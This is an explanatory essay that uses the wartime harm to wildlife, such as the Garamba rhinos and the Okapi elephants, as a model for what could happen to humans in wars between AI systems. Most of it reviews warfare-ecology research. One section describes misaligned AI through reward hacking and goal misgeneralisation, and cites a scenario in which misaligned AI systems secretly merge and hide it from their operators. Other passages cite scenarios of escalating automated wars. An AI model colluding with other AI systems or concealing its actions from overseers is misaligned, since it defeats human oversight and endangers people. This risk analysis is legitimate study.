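# Wildlife in human wars as a model for how humans could fare in wars between AI systems

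## The comparison between wildlife in war and humans among warring AI systems

Human wars regularly kill animals that neither side is fighting, and ecologists have studied the extent and causes of this harm. Researchers who study the risks of advanced artificial intelligence (AI) face a similar question about what would happen to humans if AI systems far more capable than they are went to war with one another.

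The northern white rhinoceros is among the animals that did not survive in the wild. Its last wild population lived in Garamba National Park, in the north-east of the Democratic Republic of Congo. A conservation project that began in 1984 had raised the number there from 15 to 30. Then wars in Congo and neighbouring Sudan filled the district with guns, and anti-poaching work broke down. Poachers shot the rhinos for their horns, although the wars were not directed at the animals. Two females survive, both in captivity in Kenya, according to the ecologists Daskin and Pringle in *Ecological Effects of Warfare on Wildlife*.

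### The argument in four steps

Put as an argument, the comparison runs like this:

1. Wars among humans regularly harm species that are no party to them.
2. Much of this harm needs no hostility, because sparing the animals costs something and the fighters give it little weight.
3. Humans could stand to warring AI systems roughly as wildlife stands to warring humans.
4. So humans could suffer heavy losses in a war that is not about them.

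The conclusion is only that such losses are possible, and the four steps give no probability for them. The argument as a whole is a reconstruction, though most of its steps have some basis in published work.

Step 1 rests on ecological research. Daskin and Pringle know of only two large quantitative studies, their own on African parks and a global one, and both link armed conflict with falling animal populations. Two studies are limited evidence for a claim about war in general, but most of the published case studies support the same conclusion.

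Step 2 comes only partly from Daskin and Pringle. They attribute wartime declines in large mammals to hunting for food, the trade in tusks and horns, weak law enforcement, and poaching by soldiers and officials. None of these causes requires hostility toward animals. The general explanation, that sparing animals means giving something up and fighters care too little to do so, is an inference from such cases. A bystander species is one that a conflict affects although it is neither a party nor an enemy. The cost of sparing is what a powerful agent gives up, in speed or resources, to keep a bystander alive. For example, soldiers who leave hippos alone have less meat to eat. Whether they do so depends on how much they value the meat compared with the hippos. A bystander that hardly matters to an agent can die even when sparing it would require giving up very little.

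Writers on AI have made the same point about machines. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, AI safety researcher Nate Soares asks why an AI indifferent to humans would destroy them. He quotes an older answer from Eliezer Yudkowsky, another writer on AI risk, that does not depend on a war: people are made of atoms that the AI can use for something else.

In step 3, only the gap in ability comes from published work. In *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) suggest that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than the most competent humans, may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs or fieldmice. But they analyse wars between states, above all the United States and China. Putting AI systems in the place of the armies, and people in the place of the fieldmice, is again a reconstruction. This step is also the most open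 to objection, since people, unlike fieldmice, can build armies and bargain with them.

Several writers have reached something like step 4 without comparing humans to wildlife. *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (Critch and Tsimerman, 2025) describes a scenario in which states hand their defence to fleets of drones and write their red lines into the software. One violation triggers an automatic response, which crosses a more serious red line on the other side, and the conflict keeps escalating. The machines continue fighting as the humans in each country die out. The Nation's *The Future of AI Is War*, an essay on automated military command, likewise ends with human extinction as possible collateral damage. In both cases, the machines begin by carrying out policies that people gave them. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, comes closer to step 4.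 He argues that AI systems at war with each other might have to grow quickly, or seize what humans depend on, to win.

### Warfare ecology and its three stages

The evidence for step 1 belongs to warfare ecology, the study of how preparing for war, fighting it and recovering from it change living systems. These stages can overlap, as when a state rebuilds after one war while arming for the next. The field got its name from *Warfare Ecology* (Machlis and Hanson, 2008), which found that research on war and the environment lacked depth and was scattered across disciplines, and proposed uniting it in a single field.

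War affects wildlife in three stages, which are preparation, fighting and aftermath. *Sobre la ecología de los conflictos armados* (Machlis and Hanson, 2009), a condensed Spanish version of the authors' paper, estimates that preparation takes up as much as 15 million square kilometres of land and produces up to a tenth of the world's yearly carbon dioxide emissions. Some of that land shelters wildlife. Camp Pendleton, a military base in California, includes 27 kilometres of undeveloped coast and more than 1,250 species of plants and animals, 18 of them threatened or endangered. War itself brings concentrated destruction and a scramble for anything that militias can sell. The aftermath leaves unexploded munitions, polluted water, refugees and damaged institutions. *Biodiversity Conservation and Armed Conflict* (Hanson, 2018) reviews the literature in the same three stages and concludes that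 the effects on biodiversity are predominantly negative, with some openings for conservation on training grounds and in buffer zones.

Garamba is a good reason to treat the aftermath of war as a separate stage. Daskin and Pringle attribute the loss of the rhinos to the breakdown of anti-poaching work during the conflicts of the 1990s. They are right about the cause, but the date is somewhat misleading. Armed refugees and rebel camps from the Sudanese war began to put pressure on the park in 1991, and poachers moved south through it, at first for meat. *Post-war effects on the rhinos and elephants of Garamba National Park* (Hillman Smith and Amube Ndey, 2005) nevertheless reports a stable population of around 30 rhinos from 1993 to 2003, throughout the war in Congo. The population held because foreign donors kept up their support and the guards kept up enough protection. The rhinos bred often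 enough that their numbers should have grown, so poachers were presumably taking some all along.

The rhino population then collapsed. Aerial surveys identified 30 rhinos in April 2003, 22 that August, 15 in July 2004 and 4 in November 2004, with at least a few more outside the park. Hillman Smith and Amube Ndey note that the surge in poaching coincided with a ceasefire in Sudan, which left armed men with nothing to do and opened routes through former enemy territory. Sudanese poachers, many of them former rebel soldiers and deserters, were involved in at least 70% of the poaching. In January 2005, Congo's president and all four vice-presidents supported a plan to move five rhinos to safety. The plan failed after a televised debate, when the environment minister declined to sign it with elections approaching.

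The date of the final loss is uncertain. African Parks, the organisation that now co-manages Garamba, puts it in early 2006, according to Tourism Update's *Rhinos reintroduced to Garamba*. The International Union for Conservation of Nature, in *Garamba National Park* (2025), reports no sightings since 2008 and regards the subspecies as extinct in the wild.

The University of Kent's *South African white rhinos relocated to DRC's Garamba National Park* gives a figure of around 2,360 northern white rhinos alive in 1960. The trade in horn for dagger handles and traditional medicine had removed most of them before the Congolese wars began. The small population that remained depended on a few guards and was easy to wipe out. Two details matter for the comparison with humans. The bystanders were already vulnerable before the wars, and the worst harm from the wars came after the main fighting had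 stopped.

### Kinds of harm that need no enemy

Step 2 covers several different ways for a bystander to die, and they would not all carry over to humans equally well.

Crossfire harm is death or injury from weapons aimed at someone or something else. In the 1991 Gulf War, for example, Iraq released oil as a tactic against its enemies. Machlis and Hanson report that wildlife biologists who followed the spills documented heavy seabird deaths.

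Exploitation means taking the bystander on purpose because it is useful. People who kill wildlife this way in war want meat or ivory and have nothing against the animals. In the mid-2000s, rebels killed hundreds of hippos around Virunga National Park, in eastern Congo. After a decade of war and unrest in the region, aerial surveys found 629 hippos where more than 30,000 had once lived.

A lapse of protection is harm that follows when the people or rules that protected the bystander in peacetime no longer do so. Garamba's elephants are the clearest example. When rebels took over the park headquarters in 1997, they disarmed the guards, and patrols ended. Poachers had already been in the park for years, but now nobody was stopping them. Estimates of the elephant population fell from 11,175 in 1995 to 5,874 in 1998.

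Indifferent harm is harm that an agent does not seek but does not consider important enough to avoid. The United States sprayed herbicides over Vietnam's forests, and researchers later documented eroded soil, altered animal communities and the permanent loss of forest and mangrove. The United States was not targeting the animals, but it did not treat their presence as a reason to stop.

These categories overlap. Crossfire, exploitation and lapsed protection are ways harm happens, while indifference is an attitude that usually underlies crossfire and often underlies lapsed protection. It fits exploitation less well, because a hunter intends to kill the animal, even if he would be just as happy with meat from somewhere else.

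Hostility differs in that the agent wants the bystander dead or gone. In the Pakistani province of Balochistan, automatic weapons spread during the Soviet-Afghan War and hunters depleted the wild goats and sheep. Snow leopards turned to livestock, and herders killed them in retaliation until none remained in the area. Some cases are borderline. Daskin and Pringle write that charcoal producers under militia control killed mountain gorillas in Virunga to destabilise the park. The producers wanted the gorillas dead, but their hostility was towards the park.

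Critch and Tsimerman draw their main distinction differently. They class a catastrophe as intentional if it began with an intent to kill anyone, even if most of the dead are collateral damage. That rule is sensible for assigning responsibility, but a bystander's chances depend more on whether anybody wants it dead in particular, because an indifferent agent may spare it once doing so takes little enough effort. Their scenario for an unintended catastrophe is close to pure indifferent harm, with humans as the bystanders. Machines find it more profitable to cover farmland with solar panels, pollution that is toxic to people does not harm the machines, and most humans starve. The machines also kill violent protesters "as pests", which is partly hostile rather than purely indifferent.

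### Misaligned AI systems and why several might fight

Step 3 requires AI systems that fight for their own goals. A misaligned AI system is one that pursues goals its developers did not intend. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a study of the views of 272 experts, uses a similar working definition and mentions two ways developers can introduce the problem. In reward hacking, a system learns to score well in training without doing what its trainers wanted. In goal misgeneralisation, it learns a goal that looks right in training but leads to unintended behaviour in new situations. Some experts doubt that AI has goals of its own, but according to a comment in the study, a subtask that a system sets itself while doing a job for a person is already an AI goal and can already conflict with a human one.

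A stray subtask would not be enough to cause a war between AI systems. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a fictional scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, describes a system that is "adversarially misaligned", meaning that it has settled long-term goals that conflict with its makers' goals and knows it must work against its makers to achieve them. The scenario also illustrates why there might be more than one such system. Three American companies are within a month of each other and a Chinese company is some months behind, so every AI has rivals.

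AI systems from different training runs could have different goals and need the same computers and energy to achieve them. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (2025) points out that two agents' aims are rarely identical or completely opposed, which leaves room for both bargains and conflict. This is true even of AI agents that serve their users faithfully, because the users compete.

Two systems with opposed interests can still have reason to avoid war, because war destroys things they both want. Suppose they contest 100 units of computing capacity, each has an even chance of winning, and a war would destroy 20 units. Each can expect 40 units from fighting and 50 from an equal split, so both do better by splitting. Now suppose that each believes its own chance of winning is 70%. Each then expects 56 units from fighting, and no division of 100 can give both of them that much. Rendall and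 colleagues warn that states in an AI race could misjudge their chances in this way, because AI capabilities are hard to count and measure. They also warn of shifts in power, since a side that expects to be weaker next year has a reason to fight now, before a stronger rival can reopen any deal. Both problems could plausibly arise between AI systems, and the second would be acute if one system were improving quickly.

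AI systems may be better than people at avoiding war. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio et al., 2025) suggests that superintelligent systems might cooperate more easily than humans do because they could communicate quickly, inspect each other's inner workings, and make better decisions. Copies of one system might share the same goals from the start. In the AI Futures Project scenario, the misaligned American and Chinese systems arrange something like a corporate merger instead of fighting, and they hide it from the people who run them. Such an alliance would avoid a war between the systems without making humans safe, because the allies might gain most by working together at human expense. Humans would then be a party to the conflict, so what happened to the rhinos of Garamba would be a poor guide to what would happen to humans.

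## Statistical studies of war and animal populations

The rhinos of Garamba disappeared after years of war, but a single park cannot show whether war usually harms wildlife. Disasters attract more attention than cases where the animals survived, and poachers would have shot some of the rhinos in peacetime too. A better test compares animal populations over time in many places, including peaceful ones.

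Daskin and Pringle ran a test of this kind in 2018, using animal counts from African parks. Their results are the most direct evidence for step 1, the claim that human wars regularly harm species that take no part in them. Two global studies cover far more species but provide less information about what happened to the animals.

### War and large herbivores in African parks

The research began with Gorongosa, a park in Mozambique where civil war had killed most of the large animals. Daskin wondered whether this was typical. Pringle explained in Princeton University's *The ecological costs of war in Africa* that war had harmed wildlife in some case studies from other places and helped it in others, and that nobody had measured the overall effect.

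Daskin writes in *Wildlife declines where wars rage* that he searched about 500 articles and reports for population estimates. Finding estimates from conflict areas took him three years, according to Princeton Alumni Weekly. The resulting dataset covers 253 populations of large herbivores from 36 species, in 126 protected areas in 19 countries, with counts from 1946 to 2010. A population here means one species in one protected area, such as the elephants of a single park.

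Each population needed estimates from at least two different years, which the researchers turned into a yearly growth rate, λ (lambda). If a park has N₀ animals at the first count and Nₜ animals t years later, the standard formula is:

λ = (Nₜ / N₀)^(1/t)

A population with a λ of 1 is at replacement, meaning that new animals exactly make up for the ones lost. Below 1, it shrinks. A herd of 1,000 buffalo with a λ of 0.95 shrinks by 5% a year, to 950 after one year and about 463 (1,000 × 0.95¹⁵) after 15 years. With a λ of 0.99, it would still have about 860 after 15 years. A difference of a few hundredths in λ is hard to notice from one year to the next, but it greatly changes how many animals are left after 15 years.

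Daskin and Pringle then matched each trend with the conflict frequency for the same place and period, which is the share of years in which armed conflict reached the park. A park with fighting in 4 of 20 years has a conflict frequency of 0.2. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Elephants, lions and other wild animals are exquisitely sensitive* (2018), an event counted if it killed at least one person and belonged to an organised conflict that killed at least 25 people that year. This threshold is low, and a year with one death near the park counted as much as a year with a thousand.

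By this measure, war occurred in 71% of Africa's 3,585 larger protected areas at least once between 1946 and 2010. A quarter of them had nine or more years of war.

Besides war, the researchers tested the number of people killed, the body size of the species and the size of the protected area as possible explanations. For 1989 to 2010, when better data were available, they added drought, corruption, mineral deposits, urban development and the number of people living nearby. They fitted statistical models with different combinations of these variables and compared how well each predicted the trends.

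Conflict frequency was the best predictor of changes in wildlife populations. In peaceful parks, the average population was almost exactly at replacement. In the full dataset, the average fell below replacement when about one year in 20 had conflict. In the data from 1989 to 2010, the threshold was about one year in 50. Where conflict was frequent, nearly every population was shrinking.

The later period is only 22 years long, so the threshold of "one year in 50" presumably comes from the model's fitted line rather than from 50 years of observation. The thresholds also describe averages, so they do not mean that one year of fighting dooms a particular herd, although some news coverage came close to implying this.

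Most of the other variables had no detectable effect. The exception was that, in the later period, animals did better where more people lived nearby, the opposite of what we would expect if crowding were the main threat. Perhaps parks near towns get more money and staff, but that is a guess.

Few populations died out completely, even in parks with many years of war. Daskin and Pringle take this as a sign that wildlife can usually recover afterwards. That seems right, but the result is less reassuring than it sounds because the study period was short. At a loss of 5% a year, 1,000 animals take about 90 years to fall to 10, while the study's records span 65 years at most. They would contain few extinctions even if many populations were heading towards one. Still, the study is much better evidence that wars between AI systems could cause heavy human losses than that they could exterminate humanity.

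### Where wars and rare species overlap

The two global studies measure how often war happens where vulnerable species live. *Warfare in biodiversity hotspots* (2009), by Thor Hanson and colleagues, compares the major armed conflicts of 1950 to 2000 with a list of 34 hotspots, regions that have many species found nowhere else and face serious threats to their habitats. According to Mongabay's *80% of wars between 1950-2000 took place in biodiversity hotspots* (2009), the researchers counted a conflict as major if it caused more than 1,000 deaths. Of these conflicts, 81% took place inside a hotspot, and more than 90% in a country that contains one. War occurred in 23 of the 34 hotspots, and repeatedly in most of those.

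Daskin reports that biodiversity hotspots had about five times as many major conflicts as their area alone would predict. This figure measures exposure to war rather than harm to wildlife, and Hanson and colleagues could calculate it without counting any animals. Hotspots are also very large, so a war inside one may be far from the species that qualified it as a hotspot.

*Mammal and bird species ranges overlap with armed conflicts* (Mendiratta, Osuri and colleagues, 2021) came closer to measuring harm by laying maps of conflicts between 1989 and 2018 over maps of where each species lives. Conflict had occurred somewhere in the range of at least 4,291 land mammal species and 9,056 bird species, or 78% and 85% of each group.

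Those percentages are a rough measure of exposure because they count a species as affected if conflict occurred anywhere in its range. A bird that lives from Senegal to Ethiopia would count after a battle in one corner of Nigeria. Conflict was both widespread (covering at least half of a species' range) and frequent (occurring in at least 15 of the 30 years) for only about 4% of species, or around 225 mammals and 390 birds. The share was 5–7% among species at risk of extinction.

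Mongabay-India's *Impact of armed conflicts on wildlife underestimated* (2021) compares those 615 species with the 107 that the IUCN's Red List, the standard register of extinction risk, lists as threatened by war or military exercises. The gap suggests that the official assessments overlook war, though they may have missed fewer than 500 threatened species, because some animals may live through decades of nearby fighting without much harm.

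Mendiratta and colleagues also used population trends from the Red List. According to the Wildlife Conservation Society's *Armed Conflicts a Threat to Wildlife*, species whose ranges overlapped more with conflict were more likely to be declining, especially if they were already at risk. Species with more overlap were also more likely to face hunting and deforestation. Abishek Harihar, one of the researchers, concludes that conflict multiplies other threats. That may be true, but the trends describe whole species, and a species could be declining because of logging far from any fighting. Countries with weak governments may also have more war, hunting and logging without the war having caused the other two.

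Researchers have continued to map wildlife's exposure to war. *Protected zones in context* (2023) compares the locations of armed conflicts with Key Biodiversity Areas, sites that matter for the survival of species worldwide. More maps of this kind will not show how much of the damage is due to war.

### Whether war causes the declines

The main difficulty is confounding, in which a third factor drives both things a study compares. A government that cannot pay its park rangers probably cannot pay its soldiers either. Poachers and rebels might then both move in, and the animals would decline during the war but not because of it. Daskin acknowledges that poverty, rapid population growth and institutional decay accompany both conflict and threats to wildlife. He and Pringle tested for an effect of corruption and detected none, but a country's corruption score is a poor guide to whether the rangers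 in one remote park were paid.

The same problem affects research on forests. *Towards Causal Inference for Spatio-Temporal Data* (2020), which examines conflict and forest loss in Colombia, warns that leaving out confounding factors biases the estimated effect of war.

Wildlife is also declining for reasons that have nothing to do with war. Monitored animal populations in Africa shrank by 80% on average between 1970 and 2022, or about 3% a year, according to allAfrica's *Africa's Wildlife Population Plunges By 80% in Five Decades, WWF Warns* (2026). This is the average decline across populations, not the share of all animals lost, as allAfrica's *Wildlife Populations Have Declined 73% Since 1970* (2026) explains for the matching global figure. If a group of 10 antelopes falls to 1 while a herd of 1,000 stays level, the simple average decline is 45%, although fewer than 1% of the animals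 are gone. Anyone who looked only at war zones would blame war for this general decline. The 2018 study guards against that mistake by including peaceful parks, and its finding that animal numbers there held steady is one of its more persuasive results.

Wildlife can also affect war. In *Wildlife and Conflict*, Pincus (2025) studied international bans on trade in endangered animals and trees. After a ban, the chance of armed conflict in the habitat of the animals it covered rose by about 2.6 percentage points, or roughly a third of its previous level. Pincus argues that bans make the goods scarcer and more expensive, which gives armed groups that sell them the money to fight.

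Pincus used ivory to test this explanation. The body that administers the bans authorised one-off sales of stockpiled ivory in 1998 and 2007, which increased supply without legalising the trade in the countries where elephants live. The chance of conflict in elephant habitat fell by 23%. If Pincus is right, a high ivory price can bring both poachers and war to the same park, and anyone who simply compared elephant numbers with war years would blame the war for all of the damage. This objection is weaker for antelopes and buffalo, which people mostly hunt for meat.

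Elephant carcasses allow a stricter test. Rangers at 77 sites in 39 African and Asian countries record the carcasses they find and try to establish which elephants poachers killed. Comparing each site with itself over time controls for fixed differences between sites, such as remoteness. Comparing sites in the same country and year also controls for national shocks, such as a coup. On average, poachers had killed about 47% of the dead elephants. Between 2002 and 2014, the start of a conflict within 100 kilometres of a site raised that share by 6 to 10 percentage points.

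Poaching also stayed fairly level in the years before a conflict, jumped when the conflict began and then slowly returned to its old level. Gradual institutional decay would not produce such a jump. This is the best statistical evidence that war itself kills wildlife, though it comes from elephants, whose tusks are unusually valuable. By a rough extrapolation, conflict led to some 80,000 illegal elephant killings in those years, but this relies on the strong assumption that rangers always found the same share of the carcasses.

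### The animals nobody counted

War also makes animals harder to count. The 126 protected areas in the 2018 study are less than 4% of the 3,585 on the map. A park needed at least two usable counts to be included, which skews the sample towards parks that are safe, famous or well funded.

Daskin and Pringle acknowledge that the data are uneven. In the Living Planet Index, a database used in many studies of wildlife trends, 81% of the data on Africa's large herbivores, carnivores and primates come from South Africa, Tanzania, Kenya, Zimbabwe and Uganda. Much of West Africa and the Congo Basin has few or no reliable counts, although some of the longest wars were fought there. Even within the well-studied countries, a few famous parks get most of the attention.

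Some enormous losses have therefore gone almost unnoticed. *Effects of publication bias on conservation planning* (2019) gives the example of the Chinko basin in the Central African Republic, where ivory poachers reduced thousands of elephants to a few hundred at most. The surrounding region has had three decades of recurring war, and its remoteness makes surveys expensive. *Large mammal population trends in Comoé National Park (1958–2022)* notes that political instability in West Africa has made it hard even to repeat a count with the same method.

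Changes of method matter because λ depends entirely on the counts. Suppose a park has 1,000 zebra at the time of each of two surveys five years apart, but the second survey misses 200 because part of the park is too dangerous to fly over. The formula gives a λ of about 0.956, an apparent decline of more than 4% a year, even though the population is the same size.

*Caught in the crossfire*, a study of the Philippines, reports fewer recorded species in areas with more conflict. The pattern was clearest for birds and insects, which the researchers attribute to their being easier to find and collect than mammals or reptiles. It can be hard to tell whether a lack of records means that the animals have gone or that biologists did not survey the area.

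These gaps could bias the African results in either direction. The study understates the harm if the worst-hit parks never had a second count, and overstates it if biologists returned mainly to parks with a notorious collapse. Daskin and Pringle expect that large mammals fared even worse outside protected areas, where they have hardly any data. That could matter a good deal, since most fighting may happen there. In the Philippines, only 6% of conflict events between 2000 and 2021 took place in protected areas.

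The choice of species also affects the results. Large herbivores are comparatively easy to count, and Daskin chose large mammals partly because hunters want their meat, which may make them especially vulnerable in wartime. The results therefore probably overstate the effect of war on a typical frog or songbird. They may understate the effect on carnivores. A thousand kilograms of prey will feed only about 15 kilograms of predator, so carnivores start out rare and can disappear when their prey runs short. The finding that populations seldom collapse completely comes from herbivores, and there is no good reason to extend it to carnivores.

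Even among hunted mammals, averages can hide large differences. The 2018 study found no effect of body size, but *Warfare-induced mammal population declines in Southwestern Africa*, a regional study, found that losses depended on how a species lives and breeds, on its habitat and on which animals hunters preferred. Both findings can be true, because the preferences of hunters in one region may not show up in a continental average.

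### Why the number of war years might matter more than the number of deaths

The oddest result of the 2018 study is that bloodier conflicts were not detectably worse for wildlife. Hugh Possingham, then chief scientist of the Nature Conservancy, who was not involved in the research, told Princeton University that the mere presence of conflict predicted the declines well, though one might have expected its scale to drive them.

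Daskin's educated guess is that most of the harm comes from social and economic disruption. War weakens the institutions that protect wildlife and leaves people less able to pay for them. In the terms used earlier, this is largely a lapse of protection. It need not worsen as the death toll rises, because rangers who fled after ten deaths are already gone when the toll reaches a thousand.

A made-up example shows how this could produce the result. Suppose fighting kills 500 people in each of two parks over 20 years. The deaths all happen in one year in the first park, and are spread evenly over ten years in the second. Suppose also that patrols stop for any year with fighting, and that a herd shrinks by 10% in a year without patrols and otherwise stays level. A herd of 1,000 would end up at 900 in the first park and about 349 in the second.

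Some independent evidence supports the idea that protection makes this much difference. African Parks, Garamba's co-manager, has taken over several struggling reserves. *Private management of African protected areas improves wildlife and tourism outcomes* estimates that African Parks' management cut elephant poaching by 35% compared with the average in similar areas. This makes it plausible that more elephants are killed when good management is lost, but it does not prove that wars do their damage this way.

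If they do, the size of a war would be a poor guide to the danger for bystanders. A long series of small clashes between AI systems could then be worse for humans than one large battle, provided that each clash interrupted something people need to stay alive.

More mundane explanations are also possible. The published data give human deaths only for 1989 to 2010, so the finding about deaths rests on 172 population trends instead of 253, which could be too few to detect a modest effect. Death tolls from remote areas are also unreliable, and they are a poor measure of how many hungry, armed people are nearby, which is probably what matters to animals such as buffalo. Possingham suggests that conflict may be partly a symptom of social and institutional problems that are the main cause of the declines. In that case, a ceasefire alone would not save many animals. Researchers cannot tell from population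 counts which explanation is right, because the counts show how many animals were left but not how the others died.

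## Case studies of how war reaches animals

People on the ground often know how the missing animals died. Hunters remember what they killed and how, rangers find carcasses, and ivory traders know where their goods came from. Case studies gather this evidence for one war or one park at a time. They don't reliably show how much harm war does overall, but they show how war causes that harm much better than animal counts do.

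Gaynor, Fiorella and colleagues (2016), in *War and wildlife*, reviewed 144 such studies from around the world, drawn from academic journals and "grey" literature, such as reports by charities and governments. They listed every mechanism reported in the studies for an effect of war on wildlife, and identified 24 "pathways". Ten are tactical, meaning they come from the fighting itself or from the effort to feed and fund it. The other 14 work through changes that war makes to institutions, where people live and how they earn a living.

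Few of the case studies tested cause and effect, so the researchers deliberately set a low standard and recorded any pathway that data trends, interviews or anecdotes suggested. A count of 30 for a pathway means that 30 studies mentioned it, and does not measure how many animals died that way.

### What the 144 studies report

Of the 144 studies, 94% cite at least one pathway that harms wildlife and 33% cite at least one that helps. The average study cites 4.2 pathways, because the causes tend to occur together. In Afghanistan, for example, people came to rely more on wild food when guns were easy to get and nobody was enforcing the hunting laws, so it would be hard to attribute a given animal's death to any one of these causes.

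Weakened enforcement is the most common pathway, appearing in 67 studies, or just under half. The most common tactical pathway is killing by mines, bombs and chemicals, which appears in 30 studies. The refuge effect, in which wildlife benefits because danger keeps people out of an area, is the most common of the six helpful pathways and appears in 35 studies.

Many of the 18 harmful pathways that Gaynor and colleagues list fit into the categories of crossfire harm, exploitation and lapse of protection, although their paper does not use these categories. The table adds up mentions, so a study that cites several pathways counts several times.

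| Kind of harm | Pathways and number of studies | Total mentions |
|---|---|---|
| Lapse of protection | Weaker enforcement (67); less conservation and research (44); weaker traditional rules (34); loss of international support (21) | 166 |
| Exploitation of animals | Displaced people hunting for food (34); hunting to feed combatants (27); ivory and other valuable products sold to fund war (19) | 80 |
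| Crossfire harm | Mines, bombs and chemicals (30); damage to the environment as a tactic (23) | 53 |
| Competition for land and resources | Displaced people gathering wood and other resources (42); greater demand for natural resources as farming and trade decline (35); more logging and mining (33); refugee camps (27) | 137 |
| Conditions that make killing easier or more profitable | More guns (29); new trade routes (28); armed groups based in protected areas (16); fewer jobs in conservation and tourism (16) | 89 |
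| Killing for political reasons | Animals as targets or hostages (11) | 11 |

Lapse of protection is the largest category, but it leads to deaths only when someone comes to kill the animals after the rangers leave, usually for meat or ivory. Many mentions of lapsed protection and of exploitation therefore probably describe the same deaths. Crossfire makes up only about a tenth of the mentions of harm, even if it includes tactics such as stripping forests of their leaves to remove the enemy's cover.

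Indifference therefore describes only part of the harm. A soldier who shoots a buffalo for dinner means to kill it, although he would be less likely to do so if his army supplied enough food. Machines do not eat, so a war between AI systems would lack one of the main reasons people kill wildlife in wartime, unless humans were useful to the machines in some other way. Lapsed protection and competition for land and resources seem to carry over more easily to humans in such a war.

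The 11 studies of political killing suggest that armed groups can also use a bystander that powerful outsiders care about, either as a hostage or for good publicity. Gaynor and colleagues recount that rebels in Congo threatened in 2007 to kill Virunga's gorillas if officials struck back at their advance. The gorillas were worth threatening only because someone else cared about them. Other armed groups have promised to protect rare animals, including the northern white rhino, to win sympathy abroad.

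The mix of causes also depends on the kind of war. Bombs, mines and chemicals are the leading cause in the Middle East, cited in 11 of 17 studies. Half of the Middle Eastern studies concern wars between states, which tend to be shorter and use more destructive tactics. The African studies mostly concern long wars between governments and rebels, and African militias often live off the land. Crossfire is probably a small share of the total partly because civil wars dominate the sample. Two well-supplied armies with heavy weapons might hunt less and do more accidental damage.

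The choice of animals also biases the evidence. More than two thirds of the studies of particular animals discuss mammals, while 1% discuss invertebrates. Studies of a single species are mostly about elephants and great apes. People kill elephants for ivory and antelopes for meat, but militias don't fund themselves by selling frogs. Studies of animals other than mammals cite bombs and chemicals as often as weak enforcement. If biologists had studied more frogs and fish, such crossfire would probably make up more of the total.

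The 144 studies also cover far fewer than 144 wars. The 67 African studies cover only 14 conflicts, so a heavily studied war such as Congo's is counted many times. *Gorillas in the midst*, by Glew and Hudson, points out that evidence on war and conservation is often anecdotal and difficult to hold to strict quantitative standards. The Gaynor review is best read as a list of the ways war can harm animals, with a rough idea of which are common. Two of the cases with better data show how one of these causes leads to another.

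### Elephants in the Okapi Reserve

The Okapi Faunal Reserve covers 13,700 square kilometres of forest in north-eastern Congo. When war began in 1996, it had one of the largest populations of forest elephants in the region. It is one of the few places that researchers surveyed the same way before and after a war. Beyers, Hart and colleagues (2011), in *Resource Wars and Conflict Ivory*, combined the two surveys with a history of what armed groups did there.

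Elephant poaching had almost stopped after the international ban on the ivory trade in 1989. In 1996, soldiers and rebels moved in, looted the park headquarters and disarmed the guards. They brought in hunters and opened ivory and bushmeat markets around the reserve. Rebels backed by Uganda took over in 1999, and by 2000 army deserters were running large poaching camps. The worst killing came between 2002 and 2004, when rival militias clashed in areas with many elephants.

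Elephants supplied the war with meat and ivory. Armed forces in the region ate the meat, and both rebel commanders and businessmen were involved in trading the ivory to Uganda and the Central African Republic. Attempts to stop this had little effect. In 2000, a joint operation by park staff, soldiers and charities caught 20 poachers in five months and recovered 117 kilograms of ivory. Two years later, investigators estimated that about 6,500 kilograms had left the reserve and its surroundings in 12 months.

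Forest elephants are difficult to see, so the survey teams counted their dung. In 1994 and 1995, they walked straight lines through the forest at 51 locations and recorded the piles they saw and each pile's distance from the line. Observers miss more piles at greater distances, so researchers can use the recorded distances to estimate how many were missed. Between 2005 and 2007, teams returned to the same places and again covered 280 kilometres. They found 286 piles, down from 460. After correcting for missed piles, the researchers estimated that density had fallen by 48%, from 4.09 piles per hectare to 2.13.

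Turning dung into elephants takes one more step:

elephants per km² = dung piles per km² / (piles per elephant per day × days a pile lasts)

The researchers assumed that an elephant produces 19.77 dung piles a day and that a pile lasts 44 days. The first survey found the equivalent of 409 piles per square kilometre, which gives 409 / (19.77 × 44), or about 0.47 elephants per square kilometre. The second survey gives about 0.24. Over the whole reserve, the estimated population fell from 6,439 elephants to 3,288.

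Those totals are less precise than they look. The figure for dung piles per day comes from elephants elsewhere, and the time a pile lasts varies with the weather. The 48% decline is more reliable, because errors in either figure cancel out if they were the same in both surveys. But the two surveys' margins of error overlap, and the decline only just passes the usual test for statistical significance. The population may have fallen by much less or much more than half.

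Ivory records give a separate estimate of the loss. Reports and seizures added up to about 23,700 kilograms, or roughly 3,400 dead elephants at 6.9 kilograms each, while the dung surveys imply a loss of 3,151. The close match is probably partly coincidence, since some of the ivory came from outside the reserve and some killing went unreported. Most of the total comes from undercover reports, including 17,000 kilograms between June and December 2004. *Forest Elephant Crisis in the Congo Basin* gives the same weight for six months of 2003, in an area of forest almost twice the size of the reserve. If both figures come from the same reports, a good deal of the ivory may have come from outside the reserve. It still seems clear that poachers killed thousands of elephants in the reserve.

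The surveys also show where elephants were still living after the war. Human factors, such as nearby deforestation and distance from the park headquarters, explained 17% of the variation in where elephants were before the war and 70% afterwards, although 51 locations are not many for a model with five variables. The best single predictor was now distance from the headquarters at Epulu, where the remaining patrols had their main base, and habitat made almost no difference.

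In this case, wildlife was exploited after its protection lapsed, a harm that did not require stray gunfire. Armed men removed the guards, then hunters arrived, and a market for animal products kept the hunters there.

### From spears to automatic rifles in Angola

Armed groups brought hunters with them into the Okapi Reserve, whereas war in Angola gave better weapons to people who already hunted. *From spears to automatic rifles* (Braga-Pereira, Bogoni and Alves, 2020) examines this change in and around Quiçama National Park, a mixture of savannah and forest. The Soviet Union and the United States backed opposite sides in Angola's civil war, which lasted from 1975 to 2002, and automatic rifles spread from the militias to ordinary citizens.

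Nobody was monitoring wildlife there during the war, so in 2017 the researchers interviewed 115 hunters, aged 20 to 80, recruited through other hunters' recommendations. For each kind of animal, the hunters listed the techniques they had used before, during and after the war. The table shows how many times they mentioned some of the main techniques.

| Technique | Before 1975 | 1975–2002 | After 2002 |
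|---|---|---|---|
| Spear | 739 | 122 | 285 |
| Bow and arrow | 150 | 5 | 0 |
| Automatic rifle | 5 | 746 | 2 |
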